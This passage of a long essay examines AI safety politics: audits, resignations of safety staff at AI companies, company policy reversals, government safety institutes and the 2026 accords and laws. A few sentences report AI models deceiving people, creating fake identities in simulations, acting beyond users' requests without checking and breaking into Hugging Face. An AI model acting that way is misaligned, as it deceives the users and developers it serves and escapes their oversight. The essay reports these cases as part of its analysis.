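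A legal right of access would deal with the other dependence. Illinois has gone partway towards one. Its legislature passed a bill with broad support (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (WGLT 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Large developers must now "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance.

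PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the law as forcing companies to prove that their systems are safe before release. The audit clause is narrower, because it has auditors check compliance with the law's requirements rather than look for any danger that worries them. The company also hires the auditor, so although it can no longer refuse all outside scrutiny, it may be able to replace an auditor it finds too strict, as companies do with accountants.

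Rules elsewhere have a similar gap. Both the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a voluntary American standard call for independent outside assessors in some circumstances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that risk-management standards offer little guidance on how to make assessors independent. A stronger law could let a public body choose the assessor, or stop a company from dismissing its assessor without giving a reason.

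Public money could reduce the field's dependence on donors, and some is already available. Britain's AI Security Institute has contributed to METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. But the US National Science Foundation set up its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy, the largest private donor. A government can also be a difficult funder, especially if it wants its own AI companies to win.

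Companies could also pay for research without choosing what gets studied. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980 with roughly equal funding from carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 2000 it confirmed two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, even though that result was unwelcome to carmakers. The nearest equivalent in AI is a research fund of a little over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started in 2023 with several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. Unlike the institute, the fund did not get half its money from a government agency.

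## How much can safety staff inside AI companies decide?

Many researchers who fear AI have taken jobs at AI companies, where they can study unreleased models and work alongside the people who decide when to release them. In 2026 several left, saying that their employers kept putting competition with other companies ahead of safety.

### The argument for joining

The case for joining an AI company starts from the belief that somebody will build powerful AI whatever worried people do. Whoever builds it will decide how much care to take, so it is better if some of the builders are worried. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic's founders reasoned roughly like this. Zarkesh joined the company in 2024 largely because of that belief, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026.

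The more people act on the belief that somebody will build AI anyway, the truer that belief becomes. Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years before he resigned in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his farewell post, in which he asked other researchers whether they should really keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He thought recent accidents had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. Benton also wants a slower pace, but points out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that companies that restrain themselves together could be breaking competition law.

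Zarkesh adds that Anthropic has a motive to doubt that such agreements would work. The company justifies its own speed by saying that it can't trust others to lead, and that excuse would weaken if it thought better of OpenAI. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic also sped up the race by advancing the technology itself and pushing OpenAI and Google to keep up. But one researcher's resignation hardly slows the race, so this objection counts more against founding an AI company than against taking a job at one.

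An AI company's control over how carefully it builds depends partly on its competitors. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but he also said that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (quoted in Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Laws and outside inspectors could also determine how carefully companies work. While those remain weak, a company's own habits matter a great deal, which is the strongest argument for joining one.

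The weakest part of the argument for joining AI companies is the assumption that worried people will have influence once they are there. Coxon and Zarkesh both feared the technology, yet the argument led them to work on making models more capable. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that being more careful than the competition is enough. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he isn't sure what the right thing to do is in these circumstances, but argues that anyone who decides to build superintelligence takes on an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it.

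### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them put off leaving and gives voice more time to work. Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But the members who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics.

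Hirschman also considered organisations whose failures harm even people who have left. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, whereas parents who move their child out of a bad school escape most of its problems. An official who opposes the war may stay to prevent something worse, and staying seems more necessary as things get worse. Hirschman was thinking of American officials during the Vietnam War, and he thought this reasoning kept people from resigning when a resignation might have done some good.

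The same problem exists in AI companies. Quitting would not protect an employee from human extinction, so the argument for staying gets stronger as the danger grows. An employee who fully accepts this argument will never find a reason to leave, however badly the company behaves. It helps to decide in advance what company behavior would justify leaving, and to write it down.

### What insiders have obtained

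By the mid-2020s the leading companies had safety teams, published safety frameworks, and tested models for dangerous abilities before release. They also published system cards, which describe how a company tested a new model and what it found. People from the movement helped create most of these practices, which let outsiders notice when a company broke its word. But a company can publish an alarming test result and release the model anyway, so a report doesn't show that safety staff decided anything.

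A cancelled release is better evidence of whether safety staff have real influence or have been co-opted. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The news came out a day before the company's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

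It is less clear how much influence safety staff had on OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and by September the company was under heavy pressure from the press and governments, so its executives may have wanted to cancel the model as much as its safety staff did. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but finds it alarming that the choice was OpenAI's to make. He notes that OpenAI intended to build later versions on the same base model, so it had postponed a product more than abandoned one. Britain's AI Security Institute had also just reported that in simulations the Astra model already on sale created fake identities to deceive software developers, and that it attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

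Employees have also spoken up collectively. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training, partly in response to the letter and partly to investigate what their models had done. The pauses had limits, since OpenAI told reporters that it had begun to train a much more powerful model on 28 August. (By late September it had stopped training its most advanced models.)

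Some OpenAI employees opposed their own management in politics. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wanted Alex Bores to lose a primary election for Congress in New York because Bores supported the right of states to pass AI safety laws. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the biggest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him. Their salaries and shares had given them the means to oppose Brockman, which is evidence against the theory that money always keeps employees silent.

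### Promises that companies took back

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much cleverer than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's computing power later increased tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 per cent.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to attractive new products. *Fortune* reported soon afterwards that the team had never received the promised 20 per cent of computing power. OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its other research groups so that safety would be part of all its work. That can be a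 sensible way to organise a company, but it leaves safety researchers without a budget of their own.

In February 2026 journalists reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Mission Alignment team, a small group that explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. This was a smaller loss than the end of Superalignment, because the team's main job was communication, but both cases show that a safety team exists only as long as executives want it to.

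Anthropic made its most important reversal in the same month, when it revised its safety framework and dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals were doing. That commitment had been in the framework since 2023. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports, and to delay development if it was ahead of its rivals and thought the danger of catastrophe was significant.

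The argument for joining an AI company is also an argument against stopping alone. If somebody will build the technology anyway, and it is better for careful people to be in front, then stopping alone is a mistake. The belief that attracted worried researchers to Anthropic therefore also undermined the promise that many of them valued most. In Zarkesh's account, this happened gradually. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that made models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the front without speeding up the race, and eventually decided it was good to push towards AI that improves itself.

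Anthropic could reply that it later made sacrifices that no rule required. Zarkesh, who no longer believes that the world is better off because the company exists, still credits it with delaying its next large training run, moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. These steps are good evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously. But the company took them after a summer of accidents, a mass letter from employees and growing public alarm, so we can't infer from them what its leaders would do in a quieter year.

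### Why some people left

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He added that Google had behaved responsibly, whereas the people who resigned in 2026 made accusations against their employers.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, not fake. Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, so nobody could say he was trying to raise their value. According to Antonin,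 his post received more than 115 million views.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) recounts that he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. After three and a half years, he was one of the company's longest-serving employees. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then fixing them. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have several layers of protection against a single human error. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and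 security practices.

Robinson was in charge of the safety reports, a job that was one of the concessions insiders had won, yet he thinks the company leaves too little time for care. If he is right, the reports alone haven't slowed the company down enough.

Former employees used to risk losing much more money by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. Under the old terms, fewer people would have resigned in 2026, or at least they would have said less in public.

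In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio urges more people to leave these companies. He admits that he ignored warnings about AI for years because he loved his research and did not want to believe it could do harm. He grants that people inside the companies have much more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

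Bengio also writes in the essay that LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded in Montreal, needs people; it is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He had argued for slowing down AI long before he was recruiting, so this is no reason to dismiss him. The problem Hirschman identified is more serious. If everyone who puts safety first takes Bengio's advice, the companies will be left with people who don't put safety first.

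Whether safety staff reduce the total risk depends largely on how their work affects both the danger of each model and the number of dangerous models released. Suppose it makes a typical model 10 per cent less likely to cause a catastrophe, but also lets the company release such models 20 per cent more often. The total risk is then about 8 per cent higher (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If the company releases them only 5 per cent more often, the total risk is about 5.5 per cent lower. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who share the same fears can honestly disagree about whether to stay at the company.

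### Why others stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post in agreement. He said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior staff were the most worried, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

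Hubinger and Marks spoke out about as bluntly as anyone could while keeping a job. Their positions made them hard to ignore, because a company can dismiss a former employee as bitter or out of date more easily than it can dismiss the person now in charge of solving the problem. Coxon's exit apparently gave them the occasion to speak, which supports Hirschman's view that leaving and complaining can reinforce each other.

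Joe Carlsmith made the case for staying in November 2025, before the crisis of 2026. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) explains that he was joining the company to help write the description of how Claude, its AI model, should think and behave. He supported restraint in making AI more capable and thought the risk of extinction was substantial. But somebody was going to decide what values Claude would have when millions of people used it, and he thought he could help do that well. This is a stronger reason than a general wish to have influence inside the company, because he could name the decision he expected to affect.

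Carlsmith said he spoke only for himself, though he had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. Readers of the LessWrong version, *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, argued about whether safety researchers should accept company shares. One thought it especially important for Carlsmith, as a future public voice on AI, to have as few conflicts of interest as possible. Another suggested that a warning is more believable when it could cost the speaker money. Both points are reasonable, but the second is only a reason to believe employees who raise alarms, as Hubinger does, and not a reason to trust those who own shares and stay silent.

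Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, describes former colleagues as terrified by the systems they are building. They fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left to join METR, which evaluates AI companies from outside, and argues that politicians won't slow AI down as long as only the companies can see how fast it is moving. Benton no longer earns an insider's salary but still uses an insider's knowledge to speak up about AI.

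People who stay at AI companies and people who quit both have reason to suspect their own motives. Zarkesh noticed a habit of reasoning towards comfortable conclusions only after leaving Anthropic. Coxon described an atmosphere of resignation, in which people decided the race was happening and tried to do their own work as safely as possible. But people who have quit also want to believe they were right, and few people leave Anthropic, so those who do may not be typical. Their testimony is more useful on events inside the company than on the company's effect on the world.

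### AI ethics teams went through it first

Several of the same companies had hired AI ethics researchers before safety became a large department. The best-known case is Google's Ethical AI team. After Google forced out Timnit Gebru, one of the team's two leaders, in December 2020, more than 2,000 employees signed a public letter of protest. Google promised to change some of its procedures but did not reinstate her. In February 2021 it also dismissed the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company.

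*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. These workers struggled to get attention from colleagues focused on launching products. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on. Company policies gave them little power, so raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

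Safety staff have faced many of the same problems as ethics staff. Robinson complained about the rush from one launch to the next, and OpenAI disbanded two teams in reorganisations. But safety concerns have been easier to measure. OpenAI had tests for deception, so it could say that a model had failed them, whereas an ethics researcher who thinks a product will treat some users unfairly may have no comparable test to cite. Safety researchers also tend to be expensive and hard to replace, so their threats to leave carry more weight.

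The content of the criticism probably matters too. Gebru's paper argued that very large language models had serious costs and that researchers should consider whether they needed to be so large. That challenged the direction of Google's research. The claim that AI might kill everyone is more frightening, but it fits with Anthropic's belief that careful people need to build the technology. Hubinger's remark that the company had no plan was harder to fit with that belief, and he made it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It is to the company's credit that he was free to do so. Safety staff at other companies don't always seem to have this freedom. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, though outsiders can't tell whether they were whistleblowers, careless or neither.

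### Who can stop a release?

Safety staff can advise, test, publish and persuade, but other people hold nearly all the formal powers.

| Lever | Who controls it | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Money, people and computing power for safety | Executives | A reorganisation |
| A published safety framework | The company | A new version |
| Holding back a model | Executives and, at OpenAI, a committee of the board | A later decision to release it |
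| Choosing four of Anthropic's seven directors | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders |
| Resigning in public | Any employee | Nothing, though a gag clause or unvested shares can discourage it |

Since January 2026, California has barred AI companies from punishing certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. The law makes it safer for them to give a warning but doesn't oblige the company to act on it.

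Formal powers can also fail when used. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the authority to do this, and the company's unusual structure was partly meant to let directors put the mission ahead of profit. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. The dispute was more about trust than any particular safety decision, but it showed that the threat of exit, which Hirschman saw as a way for members to discipline management, can also protect a chief executive from the board.

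Anthropic's trust could run into the same difficulty. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance its social mission against its shareholders' interests. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita described a possible fight over whether to hold back an advanced model for a few months of extra tests. The founders and employees could ally against the trustees and take away their power, he said. Getting all seven founders to agree would be difficult, so the trust is much harder to remove than a safety team. But its members still have to choose good directors, and those directors have to be willing to make an expensive decision.

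Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made such decisions more expensive. A delay that once disappointed a few investors can now lower the share price the same afternoon. NPR reports that the company's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, which averages about $44 million each. (If that total includes the founders, who own more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million.)

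Anthropic's listing came at a tense time for the company. Three former employees and two other people familiar with it told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, which now disagrees about the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and in November more than a thousand people signed a statement calling the company unsafe. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company still wanted to make AI companies compete on safety and to prove that careful development could succeed commercially.

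*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains much of this disagreement. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold and costly decisions and a relatively strong safety culture, which he still considers inadequate. If alignment is hard but careful engineers can solve it with roughly their present methods, Anthropic is a good place for someone worried about AI risk to work. If alignment is much harder, being the most careful company in the race is not enough. How much influence safety staff appear to have therefore depends on how hard alignment is, even if they win the same arguments with their managers.

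A stock market listing could help safety staff in some ways. Money from new shareholders makes a company less dependent on its next product, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the day trading began. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." The promise has no thresholds and no penalty, so it is weaker than the rule the company abandoned in February. But Amodei made it in front of his new shareholders, and the company had already warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI could be an existential risk. That will make it harder for them to object if he delays a model.

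## What did the concern gain and lose in government?

A government can make a company delay a model even if the company's shareholders object. It can also bind every company in the country, so that a careful one doesn't fall behind a domestic rival. People who thought competition was making AI companies cut corners therefore had good reason to want the state involved. Since 2023 they have gained government testers, public money and a prime minister whose warnings are much like their own, but little legislation.

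### Kingdon's policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly take up a subject that specialists have discussed for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that three processes run largely independently. Officials start to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis or a striking statistic. Specialists develop proposals, most of which governments never adopt. Politics changes through elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

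A subject has its best chance when all three come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so it helps to have a proposal ready and somebody in a position to promote it. The proposal may be older than the problem it is eventually attached to. Kingdon also distinguished the agenda, the subjects officials take seriously, from the alternatives they choose between. In his cases, presidents and other prominent politicians mostly set the agenda, while academics, civil servants and congressional staff contributed more of the alternatives. If AI is similar, advocates could not have put extinction on the agenda just by placing people in offices and institutes, but those people could strongly affect what governments did about it.

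### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

ChatGPT was an unusual event for this model because nothing had gone wrong, whereas officials usually react to something like a plane crash. In 2023 millions of people tried a computer program and found it far better than they expected, and the open letters gave politicians reasons to think that might be dangerous.

Ministers had at least one proposal ready to announce, a programme to test AI models for dangerous abilities, because the Alignment Research Center had already run such tests on GPT-4 before its release.

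Political conditions were most favourable in Britain. In March 2023 the government published a plan for light regulation that included little about extinction. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced a summit on AI safety. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the change in British policy to the sense of crisis and to the description of AI as a threat to humanity. Sunak also wanted Britain to matter in technology after it left the European Union, and no other country had yet claimed the lead on safety.

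Rishi Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to run a new £100 million taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that by then the question of extinction had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

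The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and the governments commissioned the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio later led. None of this required companies to do anything. Two days before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, which was the closest thing to a binding duty.

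A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber objected that the summit's idea of safety left out people whom faulty AI systems had already denied state benefits or asylum. The post also placed the feared catastrophe "hundreds of years from now", although most people who feared it thought it could come within years or decades. But it was right about the summit's emphasis. The declaration mentioned bias and privacy, but the programme was mostly about the most advanced models.

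### Donor-funded advisers in Washington

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for *Fortune*, described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and noted its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from current harms and towards distant catastrophes.

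The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had incubated. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policies. Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, and then they and the offices choose each other. Most earned a base salary of $105,000, far less than AI companies pay. One fellow had helped run a federal programme of free Covid tests, and others worked on auditing AI tools for fairness.

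His reply deals well with the suspicion that Open Philanthropy gave orders, but less well with selection, because a programme can influence policy simply by choosing people who already find certain risks important. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, less than 1 per cent of what Campos and Schiff say it had spent on AI risk by 2023. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports in its recommendation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Finding out whether the fellows changed anything would require comparing offices that took one with similar offices that didn't.

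Advocates also needed allies in Washington who did not share their main worry. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to support limits on selling advanced chips to China. Kingdon expected proposals to succeed this way, when one policy addresses several people's problems. But a politician who supports the limits so that America can win the AI race has no reason to want the race to slow down.

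The concern's connection to effective altruism later became a liability. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom". The small network had made it easy to bring people into government, but it also helped opponents describe a widespread worry as the project of one sect.

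### From safety to security

Both of the first state institutes soon changed their names. Britain launched the AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its planned tests covered weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harms to society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including crime. The announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

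The American institute's 2024 mission was to advance AI safety across a range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It became the industry's main government contact for testing, and was told to look at "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to help resist foreign regulation of American technology.

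Individual rights and bias clearly lost government attention. Worry about extinction did better in Britain, where the renamed institute kept working on loss of control and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The American wording about demonstrable risks was less favourable to this worry, because advocates fear a danger that may be impossible to demonstrate until it is too late. An institute that keeps strictly to demonstrable risks will study only the early signs of that danger.

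Both institutes kept their testers, though, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American one evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The administration disliked the word "safety" but had adopted one of the advocates' main proposals under another name. It then made the process hard for outsiders to check by keeping the framework behind President Trump's June order on reviewing advanced models confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him to publish it.

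The British institute has shown more independence in public by publishing embarrassing results about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But it is a research organisation inside a government department, and it can't stop a release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Companies may be less willing to show unreleased models to testers who could later punish them. Like the commissions John Evans studied, the institute starts from the assumption that the work will go ahead. It can report that a model is dangerous, but others decide whether to build the next one.

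### The promises of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of accidents, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks, including evaluation by outsiders and independent supervision at board level. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the accord only "a start".

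The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors at least a month before the standards are due. Still, hiring an auditor is more useful than promising to hire one, and a company that misses a public deadline will have to explain why.

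Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, went further when he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails for an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Under the first, AI would do what people want, and people could notice and step in when it goes wrong. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks and public confidence.

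The day before, the AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The first guardrail therefore requires something that the government's own experts say nobody can yet provide. Burnham created a Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and asked companies to be open and to work with the institute. He did not ask them to stop until somebody can meet the requirement, as an advocate would. The government also pointed to £500 million in the Budget, which covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as AI testing.

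The United States and China have used similar words about human control. In 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. These promises overlap less than their wording suggests. Bessent was talking about military decisions, but Burnham was worried about AI companies. A general could personally approve every missile launch while a company's AI designed its own successor with nobody watching.

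### Where advocates got law

Advocates have won binding rules mainly in the European Union and American states. The European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that lobbied to add some. The final law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among these risks.

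In California, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed a narrower bill by the senator who wrote the first one. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut their models down. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a comparable law sponsored in the state assembly by Alex Bores, the candidate OpenAI's president wanted to defeat.

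| Measure | What it provides | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Words | Nothing |
| British AI Security Institute | Staff and money | It loses a voluntary test |
| Biden's order, 2023 | A duty to share test results | Nothing since January 2025, when Trump revoked it |
| White House accord, 2026 | Words, with company staff and auditors promised | Embarrassment |
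| Burnham's call, 2026 | Words, a committee and some money | Nothing yet |
| US and Chinese statements, 2026 | Words | They don't address companies |
| California's law, in force since January 2026 | Binding duties | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding duties | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 billion under the European law and about $1 million under California's, though California prosecutors can count several violations. California's law still gives the public a document against which to judge a company's conduct.

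Britain has no equivalent. The House of Lords Library records that governments of both parties have acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. But a speaker in a Lords debate in January complained that the promised binding rules for the most powerful models had stalled (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The bill Burnham promised in November strengthens cyber security and does not regulate the models. Britain has put fewer duties on AI companies than California has, although its leaders have talked most about the danger.

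### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk makes the public care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

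Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. In the first and third experiments, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

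People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Reading about extinction did not change that order. In the first experiment, it raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. It also raised their rating for immediate harm by 0.18 points, rather than distracting them from it.

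The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the seriousness of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons. The third experiment, which asked each of its 4,800 participants about every outcome, found a rise of 0.11, too small to distinguish from no effect.

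This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people indifferent to bias. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the claim that extinction distracts from immediate harms as refuted. But the experiments measured ordinary people's opinions just after they had read something, and lawmakers also have to divide limited time. If a committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year and gives three to extinction, it has seven left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about bias as before. The committee might also decide to hold more hearings, perhaps fifteen, because extinction frightens its members.

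Government actions give mixed evidence on whether concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms. The European Union added rules on the most powerful models to a law that was mainly about present uses of AI, such as in hiring, and kept both sets of rules. Biden's order also covered both kinds of harm, and Trump revoked all of it, so both camps lost. The British institute is the critics' best case, since it dropped bias and kept loss of control. But ministers cited national security as the reason for the change and never said that extinction mattered more. A proper test would compare the hearings, staff and budgets devoted to each kind of harm before and after 2023.

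### Advocates, accidents and rivalry

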